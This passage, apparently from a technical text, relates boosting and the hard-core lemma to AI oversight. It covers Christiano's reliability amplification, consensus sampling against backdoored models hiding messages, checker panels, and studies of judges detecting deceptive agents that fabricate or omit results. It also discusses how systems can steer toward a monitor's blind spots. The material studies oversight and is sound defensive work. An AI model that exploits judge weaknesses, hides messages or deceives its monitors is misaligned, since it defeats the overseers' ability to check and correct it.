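Otherwise there is a random mix of circuits whose average accuracy is above 1/2 + γ on every such set. The inputs on which at most 1/2 + γ of the mix is right must make up less than a fraction δ of the total, because otherwise the first player could choose a set of only those inputs and hold the average accuracy to at most 1/2 + γ. On all the other inputs, a majority vote of enough circuits drawn from the mix is almost certainly right, so the vote is again a circuit that is too accurate.

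The vote needs on the order of log(1/(γδ))/γ² circuits, slightly more than boosting needs when γ is very small. The argument also gives no practical way to find the circuits or the hard-core weighting, whereas the boosting proof constructs the weights round by round.

### Making a hard problem harder

Complexity theorists use the lemma to turn mildly hard problems into very hard ones. Cryptography, for example, needs problems on which no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing, so a problem that an efficient method solves 90% of the time is too easy.

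Andrew Yao's XOR lemma gives a method. Draw k programs independently and ask, as Prairie and Tan do for their batches, whether the number of flawed ones is odd. In logic this is the XOR of the k answers. If every circuit of size s errs on at least a fraction δ of single programs, the accuracy of somewhat smaller circuits on the new question is at most about

1/2 + ½(1 − 2δ)^k.

*Hardness Amplification* (Kabanets and Akbari, 2011) explains this with a hard-core set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs. If δ is 0.1, a fifth of programs are in the set. If one of the k programs comes from it, a small circuit can hardly do better than guess that program's label, and one unknown label is enough to make the XOR unpredictable. If k is 20, the chance that no program comes from the set is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Even if the circuit is always right in that case and guesses otherwise, it is right only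 50.6% of the time.

The size of the hard-core set makes a large difference here:

| Programs in the XOR | Accuracy limit with a hard-core set of 20% | With a hard-core set of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 56.1% |

The first column also shows what a circuit achieves by judging each program separately with 90% accuracy and then computing the XOR of its answers. The lemma therefore implies that no small circuit can do much better than this obvious method.

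Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson report in *On Yao's XOR-Lemma* that Yao presented the lemma in talks but not in the paper usually cited for it, and that Leonid Levin published the first proof. All the proofs they survey must restrict circuits to a size that shrinks polynomially with ε to bring the limit on how often they can predict the XOR correctly within ε of one half. The three researchers conjecture a "dream version" in which the limit gets extremely close to one half while the circuit size shrinks only moderately. Steven Rudich observed that no proof can establish this version by using the circuit for the XOR only as a black box, because an efficient procedure could not distinguish such a tiny advantage over guessing from none.

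Boosting combines many rules to answer the original question more accurately, while the XOR lemma combines many inputs into a new question that every small rule answers badly. Both depend on small edges adding up. If small circuits had an edge on every large set, a vote of them would be accurate, so a function with no accurate circuit must have a large set on which small circuits have almost no edge. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) describes boosting and the hard-core theorem as "in some sense" dual to each other.

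### Why the circuits must shrink

The vote in the boosting proof contains all the small circuits, so it is much larger than any of them, and the proof loses circuit size as a result. Blanc and colleagues proved that no proof can avoid this loss, because a stronger lemma would be false. Lu, Tsai and Wu had shown in 2011 that proofs of a certain black-box kind must lose a factor on the order of γ².

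The argument starts with a simpler measure of size, the number of input bits that a rule reads. Consider the majority function on k = 10,000 bits, which is 1 when most of the bits are 1. It is mildly hard for rules that read 5,000 bits, because the best of them is only about 75% accurate. A hard-core lemma with no loss of size would therefore give a large set of inputs on which every such rule does hardly better than guessing.

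No large set is even that hard for rules that read one bit. Apart from exact ties, more than half of the bits in each string agree with the string's majority. In any set containing a tenth of all strings, the average share that agree is at least 50.03%, which is the figure for the most evenly balanced tenth. At least one bit must therefore agree with the majority on 50.03% or more of the set, and a rule that reads only this bit has an edge over random guessing.

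This edge is tiny, but it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k as the number of bits, k, grows. With γ of that order, γ²k stays constant, so the lemma guarantees hardness only against rules that read a fixed number of bits. The example shows that the lemma can't guarantee much more. The majority function is a vote of k one-bit rules with edges of this order, and no vote of far fewer bits closely approximates it.

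To extend the result to circuits, Blanc and colleagues replace each bit with the output of a complicated function that reads its own block of bits. A circuit that computes only one of these functions has a small edge on every large set. Approximating the majority of all the outputs well requires about as many gates as computing a fixed share of the functions separately. The functions have to be different, because a theorem of Uhlig's implies that a circuit can evaluate one such function on many inputs with about as many gates as it needs for one input. The proof counts circuits to show that suitable functions exist without identifying them, which avoids the difficult task of proving that a specific function needs large circuits.

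Kumar found a shorter argument that uses a random function of the first k bits of the input. There are too few circuits with up to about 2ᵏ/k gates to match most such functions well, so the function is mildly hard for circuits of that size. But a much smaller circuit can have an edge over guessing. The k-bit strings can be divided into groups of 1,024 that differ only in their last ten bits. In each group, one of the two answers is slightly more common by chance, and a rule that always gives that answer is right about 51.2% of the time. The rule ignores the last ten bits, so it needs only about a thousandth as many gates. Halving the edge allows groups four times as large and about a quarter as many gates, so the number of gates scales with the square of the edge, which is the γ² in the lemma.

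Kumar uses Andreev, Clementi and Rolim's 1997 method to extend the second half of this argument to all functions and all weightings, including those concentrated on a few strings. It is still unknown whether the remaining loss, the factor of log(1/δ), is also unavoidable.

### Masking the easy inputs

*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) describes hardness in terms of noisy labels instead of weights. A function is harder if it takes less noise to hide it from small rules. Suppose a hard-core set contains 20% of programs. If we keep the labels on that set and replace the others with coin flips, no small rule can distinguish the labels from random ones. The coin flips change 40% of all labels on average, since half of them happen to match the original labels. To hide a function that small rules can compute exactly, we would have to randomize every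 label, which changes 50% of them on average. Feldman's agnostic booster also changes labels rather than weights, and Feldman showed that hard-core constructions with the optimal set size of 2δ are agnostic boosters.

Gopalan and colleagues turn this into an exact equation using the hinge loss. This convex penalty depends on z, the vote for the correct label minus the vote for the wrong one, and equals 1 − z when z is below 1 and zero otherwise. Apart from a small adjustment for the edge, the lowest average hinge loss of any weighted vote equals the largest possible share of inputs in a hard-core weighting.

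This also explains why the optimal share is 2δ. Suppose a vote v lies between −1 and 1, and we answer "flawed" with probability (1 + v)/2. The chance of error is then half the hinge loss. If no such rule errs less than 10% of the time (δ = 10%), the hinge loss is at least 20%, so a hard-core weighting with 20% of the inputs exists.

The equation extends to more than two labels, but the simple picture of a hard-core set no longer holds. In Schapire's three-label example, programs are sound, accidentally flawed or deliberately flawed, and nobody can tell the two kinds of flaw apart. If the two kinds are equally common, every rule errs on half of the flawed programs. Their labels still don't look like random choices among all three, because anyone can rule out "sound". Randomly relabeling a third of the flawed programs as sound makes all three labels equally likely on them. This random relabeling,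 or noise, must therefore favor particular labels, and different measures of error lead to different kinds of noise. Gopalan and colleagues show that a single model of the labels can provide nearly optimal noise for many of these measures at once.

### What a stuck booster has found

If a smooth booster stops because the weak learner can't find a hypothesis with an edge, the current weights are a hard-core weighting for that weak learner, spread over at least a fraction δ of the inputs. The booster therefore can't get stuck on one strange program in a million unless δ is that small. AdaBoost can get stuck on so few inputs because it does not limit the weight of any example.

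The hard inputs may still be easy for a different kind of rule. Suppose a program is flawed if exactly one of two options is on, and sound otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. A rule that looks at only one option is right half the time, so the set of all programs is a hard-core set for such rules, and boosting them fails in the first round. A rule that checks whether the two settings differ is always right.

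Every hard-core set in Impagliazzo's lemma is hard only for circuits up to a certain size. The correct answers come from a fixed function of n input bits, and some circuit of about 2ⁿ/n gates computes it perfectly, so the lemma can't show that inputs are hard for everyone. If the weak hypotheses are small models, a larger model or a human expert may judge the same programs easily.

In practice, a booster may also get stuck because the weak learner missed a good rule or because some labels are wrong. One test is to train a different kind of learner on the same weighted examples. If it gets an edge on fresh examples, the first learner missed a good rule. If it doesn't, the cause is still unknown.

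An expert can see from the final weights which training programs the rules failed on, but can't use the weights to recognize the next such program. The booster computes each weight from the program's correct label, which a new program doesn't have yet.

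## Christiano's reliability amplification compared with boosting

Reliability amplification needs no correct labels, because it relies on agents to recognize one another's bad proposals. Paul Christiano published the idea in October 2016 and republished it in 2019 as part of his series on iterated amplification. His account is a sketch rather than a theorem, and much of it discusses ways the idea could fail.

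### A small chance of a bad agent

An agent here is a policy, meaning a rule for responding to whatever it observes. A benign policy works honestly for its users on every possible input. Christiano imagines drawing the agent at random. With probability 1 − ε the draw gives a benign policy, and with probability ε it gives an adversarial one, so ε now stands for the chance of a bad agent rather than a learner's target error. (In the more exact version, the distribution of agents is within a total variation distance of ε from a benign one, so no event's probability differs between the two by more than ε.)

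Reliability amplification aims to build a system that is about as capable as one agent but much less likely to be bad. The system may use any number of agents, within a time limit such as a day.

For a single decision, Christiano draws three agents, lets them talk for a while, and has each propose an action. Each agent then approves any number of the three proposals. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

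### The arithmetic of three agents

Suppose ε is 1%. All three agents are benign in 97.03% of panels, and those panels choose well. Two or more are bad with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%, the same formula as for three independent voters. Christiano counts those panels as failures. The other 2.94% of panels contain exactly one bad agent, and the scheme's reliability depends almost entirely on how those panels choose.

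If the system picked at random in such a panel, the bad proposal would win a third of the time, and the total error would be about 1%, the same as for a single agent. If the two good agents can keep the bad proposal's chance of winning down to 20%, the total error falls to about 0.6%.

To reduce the error further, each panel of three can act as one agent in a larger panel, as in Schapire's nested construction. The last column of the table assumes that the bad proposal's chance of winning stays the same at every level.

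| Chance that the bad proposal wins against two good agents | Error of one panel | Agents needed for an error below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1.01% | impossible |
| 20% | 0.62% | 59,049 |
| 5% | 0.18% | 27 |
| 0% | 0.03% | 9 |

In the best case, each level reduces the error from ε to the order of ε². Christiano expected that good agents would sometimes miss a bad proposal, and that each level would then reduce the error only by a constant factor. That constant strongly affects how many agents are needed, as the difference between 27 and 59,049 shows.

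How good must the agents' judgment be? A simpler rule than approval voting, which is not part of Christiano's proposal, makes this easy to calculate. Choose one of the three agents at random as the judge, and let it pick between the other two agents' proposals. If the judge is the bad agent, both proposals are good and it can do no harm. If the judge is good, it picks the good proposal with probability 1/2 + σ. The bad proposal therefore wins with probability

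⅔(½ − σ),

which is 20% when the judge is right 70% of the time. For small ε, the total error is roughly (1 − 2σ)ε. A judge with 51% accuracy still helps, but it only reduces an error of 1% to 0.99%. It doesn't help at all if ε is above about 2%, because too many panels then have two bad agents.

Approval voting requires the good agents to judge more accurately if the bad agent votes tactically. Suppose every agent approves its own proposal, the bad agent approves nothing else, and the good agents judge the other proposals independently. If the good agents approve each of those proposals with probability one half, the bad proposal wins 56% of the time, more often than if the winner were picked at random. The good agents must judge about 67% of proposals correctly to do as well as a random pick. If they judge 80% correctly, the bad proposal wins 18% of the time.

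### What redundant computers can take for granted

Christiano models this scheme on redundant computation, and his proposal never mentions boosting. A fault-tolerant computer calculates a result three times and keeps the majority answer. This triples the computation and reduces the error from ε to the order of ε². Christiano names three ways in which this is harder with agents.

Correct computations all produce the same answer, but good agents may propose different good actions, so they need some way to agree on one. If they can't recognize one another's actions as good, voting can't help, as in the earlier example of 99 good actions and one bad one.

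Agreement is even harder when a task takes many steps. Suppose three agents are redesigning a program and each has a different design in mind. A vote on the first change effectively chooses one agent's design, and that agent may be the only one that knows how to continue. If that agent turns out to be bad, the other two can't take over. Christiano therefore requires that the agents be able to develop a shared plan that works as well as any private one. It would also be enough for any two of them to share a plan, as long as the third could settle a later dispute between them.

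The agents also need roughly equal abilities. On a panel of two friendly humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way. A panel of three includes a bad agent nearly three times as often as a single draw does, so if the bad agent usually prevails, the panel is worse than a single agent. A bad agent can also do harm without winning the vote, by tipping the choice between the two good agents' proposals towards the one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

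Finally, agents that spend part of the day criticizing each other's proposals have less time to work on their own, so the panel loses some capability. Christiano left open whether anything can make up for this.

### Keeping up with capability amplification

Iterated amplification needs reliability amplification because its capability step makes agents less reliable. Christiano plans to alternate the two steps so that both capability and reliability rise over time.

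Suppose a capability step adds Δ′ to capability and multiplies the error by R′, while a reliability step subtracts Δ from capability and divides the error by R. If m capability steps and n reliability steps leave the error unchanged, then m log R′ = n log R. Capability still rises overall if mΔ′ is greater than nΔ. Combining the two gives Christiano's condition:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if a capability step multiplies the error by ten and a reliability step multiplies it by 0.6, as in the 20% case, it takes about four and a half reliability steps to undo the increase in error from one capability step. Those reliability steps multiply the number of agents by about 140. Each capability step must therefore add more than four and a half times the capability that a reliability step loses.

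The best case is much easier. If the chance of a bad agent, ε, starts at one in ten million, three capability steps raise it to one in ten thousand. If a lone bad agent can never win the vote, one vote then lowers the chance to three in a hundred million, below where it started. With a small enough starting ε, we can take as many capability steps as we need to make up for the capability lost in the vote.

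Christiano thought the general condition was plausible but far from certain. He wrote that without a working reliability step, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

### Comparing the two point by point

Boosting and reliability amplification both turn a small advantage into a large one by repetition, but they require the advantage in different places.

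| | Boosting | Reliability amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What the error rate averages over | Inputs, for one rule | Draws of the agent |
| Error at the start | Anything clearly below one half | A small ε |
| Faulty member | A rule that misjudges some inputs | Possibly an adversary |
| Correct labels | Required for training | None |
| Members | New rules trained on reweighted examples | New draws from the same distribution |
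| Edge over chance | The weak learner's, on every weighting | The good agents', when judging proposals |
| Support | Proof | Informal argument |

The two error rates can be very different for the same agent. Suppose every draw of an agent is harmful on the same 1% of inputs and harmless on the rest. In boosting, its error rate would be 1%, which is an excellent start. But under Christiano's definition, a benign agent must be benign on every input, so every draw counts as bad and ε is 100%.

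Even a weak learner designed to do harm can do only limited damage in boosting, because AdaBoost checks every hypothesis against the labels and gives no vote to one that does no better than chance. In reliability amplification, the only check on a bad agent is the judgment of the other agents, and the bad agent also gets a vote.

The boosting requirement that carries over most directly to reliability amplification is that the weak learner must have an edge on every distribution over the examples. A bad agent can cooperate on every decision except those where good agents can't recognize a bad proposal, so the good agents' average accuracy offers no protection. They need an edge on every decision where a bad proposal would do serious harm. But a booster improves the system by finding hard cases and training the next hypothesis on them. The panel has no labels and trains no new members, so it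 learns nothing when a bad agent finds a hard case.

Boosting also improves ability, since its final vote can be far more accurate than any of the weak learners it combines. Reliability amplification is only meant to make the usual behavior more dependable, and it loses some capability in the process.

### Inputs on which most draws fail

One of two related objections from readers of the republished proposal was that the scheme seems to rely on independent failures, since three identical agents are no more useful than one. Christiano agreed and said this is why the definition requires benign behavior on all inputs. The failures he has in mind depend on which agent is drawn rather than on the question.

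So it matters what counts as a "draw". If a training run has a 1% chance of producing a bad model, a panel of three copies of that model also has a 1% chance of being bad, because the copies are either all good or all bad. To lower that chance, the panel would need models from three separate runs, and even those might fail together if they learned from the same flawed data.

Another reader observed that the scheme makes things worse on any question where the agent is very likely to fail. With the 20% figure from the table, a panel improves on a single agent only if fewer than about 29% of draws fail on that question. If 60% fail, the panel fails 71% of the time. The reader also asked where the failures would come from, because one would expect an agent to turn bad in response to a particular input. This is a serious difficulty, since the language models that repeated the same wrong moves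 in Checkers Jumping failed in this way.

Christiano treats inputs that make every copy fail as a separate problem, security amplification. He uses himself as an example. If he had an urge to sabotage the group on one day in a million, other copies of him could outvote him. But if ten copies all heard an argument clever enough to persuade him to do it, all ten would be persuaded.

Christiano's proposed remedy is to split complicated questions into simpler ones, so that no copy sees enough of the argument to be persuaded. This works only if the simple questions are safe. Christiano thought that testers could search the equivalent of 100 million random questions for one that makes a careful person misbehave. He would feel fairly safe relying on that many, but not on 10³⁰. Splitting also loses some abilities, since people who each see only a fragment of a French sentence will translate it less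 well than one person who sees it all.

A booster trains the next hypothesis on the inputs that earlier hypotheses got wrong. Security amplification instead tries to ensure that the agents never encounter the inputs they get wrong. This requires no labels, but the agents would still fail on those inputs if they encountered them.

Another critic raised the problem of hidden errors. Reliability amplification will probably remove an error that a good agent can identify. But if no good agent can identify it, the error passes into the next round, where thousands of copies may carry it and use it in different ways.

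### What happens when the overseer fails at random

Christiano thought agents that learn by imitation need an explicit reliability step, because they may imitate the failures too. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, may already provide some protection. Suppose an overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and, one time in a hundred, gives a disastrous action 1 instead of 0. The average reward for that action is 0.01, so the agent should still learn to avoid it.

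Richard Möhn set out to test whether an explicit step is always necessary. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan, which Christiano funded. Möhn would adapt the 2018 system of Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei to reinforcement learning, add overseer failures, and measure how often the whole system failed.

The first experiments used a tiny version of the original system, without reinforcement learning, on easy tasks. The overseer was a team of copies of the agent, directed by an expert that Möhn had programmed to fail sometimes. In one encouraging result, the trained agent was more reliable than the team it had learned from. Möhn warned that such a small setup could not yield many insights, and that his mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020, apparently before running the reinforcement learning experiments.

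The encouraging result makes sense if the failures have no pattern. Random errors that occur less than half the time don't change which answer is most common, so a learner that settles on the most common answer doesn't reproduce them. The textbook's calculation of how failures compound is then too pessimistic, because it assumes the agent copies every fault. But if an overseer gives a disastrous action the highest score every time, both imitation and reinforcement learning will teach the agent to take it.

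### Identical checkers with an approval threshold

In Christiano's panel, the same agents propose and judge. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) separates the two roles. One language model generates an answer, and n identical checkers judge it independently. If at least k approve, the system returns the answer; otherwise, the generator tries again.

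They tested this on two small tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a math problem and a user then insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer. In the second task, a customer service chatbot revealed a secret password in 11 of 50 trials (22%), and six checkers reduced the failure rate to 3.2%.

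Watts and Sokol report that they required four approvals out of six. But their formula gives the error rates they predicted only if three approvals were enough. With four, it gives error rates of about 4% and 0.4%. The observed rates are close to the ones they predicted, so the stated threshold may be a mistake.

They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the system uses more checkers, if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. This holds however rarely the generator produces that output, because with enough checkers and a suitable threshold the system rejects nearly everything else.

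If the most convincing output is unsafe, the same argument implies that adding checkers makes the accepted answers less safe. Suppose 99% of answers are good and checkers approve them 73% of the time, while the other 1% are bad but checkers approve them 80% of the time. With 100 checkers and a threshold of 77 approvals, about 4% of accepted answers are bad. With 1,000 checkers and a threshold of 770, about 80% are. Average approval rates for good and bad answers would hide a few convincing bad answers if most bad answers were easy to spot.

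Even in the tests, differences among the bad answers mattered. In the math task, reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would take an estimated 50 times the resources of an unchecked answer, based on average approval rates. The estimate rose to 109 times when it used a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. Both estimates extrapolate a very long way from one math problem. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition when the number of possible answers is enormous.

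### Consensus sampling

Some bad outputs look normal. A program may contain a deliberate vulnerability that no inspection can reliably find, and a picture may hide a message. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare how likely each model was to produce a given output instead of asking the models to judge it.

The user supplies k models, a number s of them that are assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

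1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If all three give an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If the unsafe model produces an output half the time and the two safe models would each produce it once in a million times, the algorithm accepts it only about six times in a million.

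The safety guarantee has a short proof. The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting y leaves just the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and at most R rounds gives

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

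Reliability amplification doesn't require anyone to know which models are safe or which outputs are unsafe. It also withstands conspiring unsafe models better than three independent voters or identical checkers could. With R rounds, an adversary that controls the unsafe models can influence the result by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds.

The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains. To bound how often, Kalai and colleagues assume that a majority of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to many of the same outputs. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the bound on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk. If that average is one in a billion, the bound is still tiny, but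 if it is 5%, the bound is above 100% and gives no guarantee.

In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Adam Kalai suggested that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, might have about a 5% chance of working on today's models. He thinks the method is more useful against harms that an aligned model would almost never cause, such as planting a hidden message.

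Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with an image generator on 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The attack was also easy to detect because the bad source assigned its own picture a probability of one.

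For long texts, even harmless language models may overlap so little that the algorithm abstains almost every time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes this, and also shows that bad models can make safe outputs less likely to pass by giving them very low probabilities. It proposes a variant that never abstains. After R rejections, the variant chooses among the rejected outputs using the probabilities already recorded. The variant still assumes that most of the models are safe.

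The paper treats the added risk as negligible, but this holds only if the chance of reaching that final choice is negligible. If each round has a 10% chance of accepting an output, all five rounds fail 59% of the time. The variant then returns an output that consensus sampling would have withheld. Abstaining is inconvenient, but it keeps the original algorithm safe when the models don't agree.

Overseers that only answer "flawed" or "sound" avoid the problem of small overlap, because they only need to agree on the verdict. But the algorithm then adds little to a vote. If three overseers each give a fixed verdict on a program, and s is set to two, it either returns the majority's verdict or abstains. Its guarantee is also only relative to the safest overseers, much as Hedge is guaranteed only to approach its best adviser. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, which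 an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models. A program that deceives all the overseers would likewise pass.

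## Whether an AI overseer can meet the weak learning assumption

Boosting needs a weak learner, which Christiano's panel lacks because it never trains a new member. To boost overseers, we would need a procedure that meets the every-distribution assumption. For any weights a booster puts on the cases, it would have to produce a version of the overseer that beats chance on the weighted cases. Versions might differ in their training, prompt or tools. Some weighted vote of these versions would then be right about every case, by the minimax equivalence.

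An average accuracy of 90% doesn't establish this. Suppose a judge gives a fresh verdict each time and is right 95% of the time about most programs, but only 40% of the time about a hard twentieth of them. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 92.25%. A booster can reduce that by giving the hard programs more weight:

| Weight of the hard programs | Accuracy of the judge | Accuracy if we reverse every verdict |
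|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.25% | 7.75% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| 81.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% |

AdaBoost would raise the hard programs to 57% of the weight in three updates, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 64%.

### When reversing a judge helps

The judge in the last row of the table is easy to fix. It is right 40% of the time, so reversing its verdicts makes them right 60% of the time. AdaBoost does this automatically, because its formula gives a negative weight in the vote to any hypothesis with a weighted error above one half.

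The third row is the problem, because the judge and its reversal are both at chance there and the booster can use neither. A judge that reversed its verdicts only on the hard programs would be at least 60% accurate under any mixture of the two groups, but it would have to recognize a hard program without knowing the right answer. A simple check is enough if the hard programs are exactly those that run several tasks at once, but if they look like all the others, nobody can tell when to reverse.

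### A fixed judge is not a learner

A model that only answers questions is a single hypothesis, even if its answers vary. Showing it the same material in different ways may not help. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), a language model judged an agent's planned steps in stretches of five different lengths. In one setting, a majority vote over the five verdicts had a discrimination score of 0.190, compared with 0.431 for the best single length. Choosing the right length for each case with hindsight would have raised the score to 0.966, but a method that chose without seeing the labels gained nothing.

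New prompts change a judge's performance, but unpredictably. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed several instructions from a judge's prompt, including one to distrust a model's defense of its own answer. The judges assessed solutions to programming problems and were scored by macro-F1, which counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally. With the shorter prompt, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in the setting where it heard only the defense. The score of gpt-oss-20B fell from 0.79 to 0.73 in the setting where a critic also took part, perhaps partly because the model more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read. To turn prompting into a weak learner, we would need a method that finds a suitable prompt for each new weighting.

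Retraining is closer to what boosting requires. *VERA* (2026) describes judges that train periodically on corrections and selected older examples. Selecting the older examples with an internal signal of the judge's reliability recovered more accuracy on safety questions than selecting them at random, but it slightly lowered accuracy on another benchmark. A booster could tolerate that loss, because the earlier judge would still vote alongside the retrained one. Even so, AdaBoost may need hundreds of versions, which may be affordable with models but is impossible with a human expert.

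### Labels for the hardest cases

The booster needs true labels for the cases that overseers find hard. Code seems a favorable domain because tests can supply the labels, but the tests may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had language models review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the review flagged problems in 57% of them. In one task, the description says to count both the start and end dates, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten days, but the test passes only if the code returns nine.

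Faulty tests do more damage when someone is looking for mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who heard a debate endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. They traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests, which a critic can exploit. A booster would also concentrate on the programs that faulty tests mislabel, as it does on any mislabeled example.

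Another approach estimates each judge's accuracy mainly from how often the judges agree. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies this in a system called Weaver, which gives more accurate verifiers larger votes, and reports a 13.5% improvement over majority voting. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) states the method's assumption that the verifiers' verdicts are independent of one another given the true label.

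A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on flawed and sound programs. Let eᵢ be judge i's share of right verdicts minus its share of wrong ones, and let cᵢⱼ be how often judges i and j agree minus how often they disagree. Independence implies that cᵢⱼ = eᵢeⱼ, and therefore

e₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If the first judge agrees with each of the other two 62% of the time, and those two agree with each other 58% of the time, then e₁² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.16 = 0.36. So e₁ is 0.6 and the first judge is 80% accurate, which we can calculate without any labels.

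A shared blind spot makes the estimate badly wrong. Suppose three judges are always wrong about the same tenth of programs and independently right 90% of the time about the rest. Each judge's true accuracy is 81%, but the formula gives 91%. If the blind spot covers half of the programs, each judge's true accuracy is 45% and the formula gives 95%. The estimate rises as the blind spot grows, even though the judges get worse, because they always agree inside it.

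*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose behavior is too closely tied to that of the model they judge. This may reduce the problem, but the method still estimates each judge's competence on a calibration set. If that set contains few hard cases, the estimate will be weak evidence of the judge's competence on them.

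### Systems that steer towards a judge's mistakes

A booster changes the mixture of cases to help the overseer improve. A system under oversight can also change the mixture and make the overseer perform worse, even without intending to deceive it. Suppose the judge in the first example decides which programs earn a reward, and 5% of the system's flawed programs are of the hard kind. The judge passes 5% of the ordinary flawed programs and 60% of the hard ones, so it passes about 8% of all flawed programs.

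If the system then learns to produce each kind of flawed program in proportion to how many of that kind passed, the hard kind makes up 39%, 88%, and then 99% of its flawed programs over the next three rounds. By the third round, the judge passes 59% of flawed programs, although the judge hasn't changed.

Boosting would protect well against this if the weak learning assumption held. A vote that is right on every case in a set stays right whatever mix of those cases a system produces. But a capable system may also find kinds of cases outside the set.

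*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how the difficulty of judging agents changes as they become stronger. It used Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters as both agents and judges. For each size of agent, the judges saw records of 200 honest attempts at tasks and 200 deceptive ones, which included deceptions such as fabricating a result instead of admitting failure. Language models that judged the records directly were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agent and 62–71% of the time about the largest. Their edge over the 50% expected by chance therefore fell by about half, which would roughly quadruple the number of rounds a booster needs.

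The labels in this study came from a majority vote of three leading language models, so if at least two of them made the same mistake, the label would be wrong. The study shows that stronger agents' deceptions were harder to recognize, but not that agents adapt to a judge. In a separate test on other tasks, simple omissions were harder to detect than elaborate fabrications, which leave more traces. A system that learned from what got past the judge might therefore come to omit things rather than invent them.

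### People checking a model that is usually right

People who know that a model is usually right may accept its mistakes too easily. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could revise their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

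Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants were right in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). These figures imply that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right.

A score of 37.5% doesn't violate the weak learning assumption, because if the booster put all the weight on questions that the model got wrong, the rule "always reject the model's answer" would be right every time. A harder test gives equal weight to the model's right and wrong answers, so that always accepting and always rejecting would each be right half the time. Participants would then be right about 60% of the time, ten points better than chance. Some of that edge came from luck in the conversations, because in 20 of the 72 successes the model had argued for the correct answer after all.

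Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test showed no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong.

More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes per question researching online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. These participants were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they earned $15 for each correct answer.

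Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. If they made mistakes on different questions than GPT-4 did, people like them would be more useful to a booster than another assisted group with the same bias.

### Judges with a critic

Adding a critic is one way to vary an overseer. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model propose an answer and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The judge received only the proposer's defense of the answer in a format called consultancy, and also received arguments from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree, in a format called debate. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

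Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. One of the three gains halved when the judge had a simpler prompt. Their error counts also imply the following approximate figures:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate | Accuracy with right and wrong answers weighted equally, consultancy | The same, debate |
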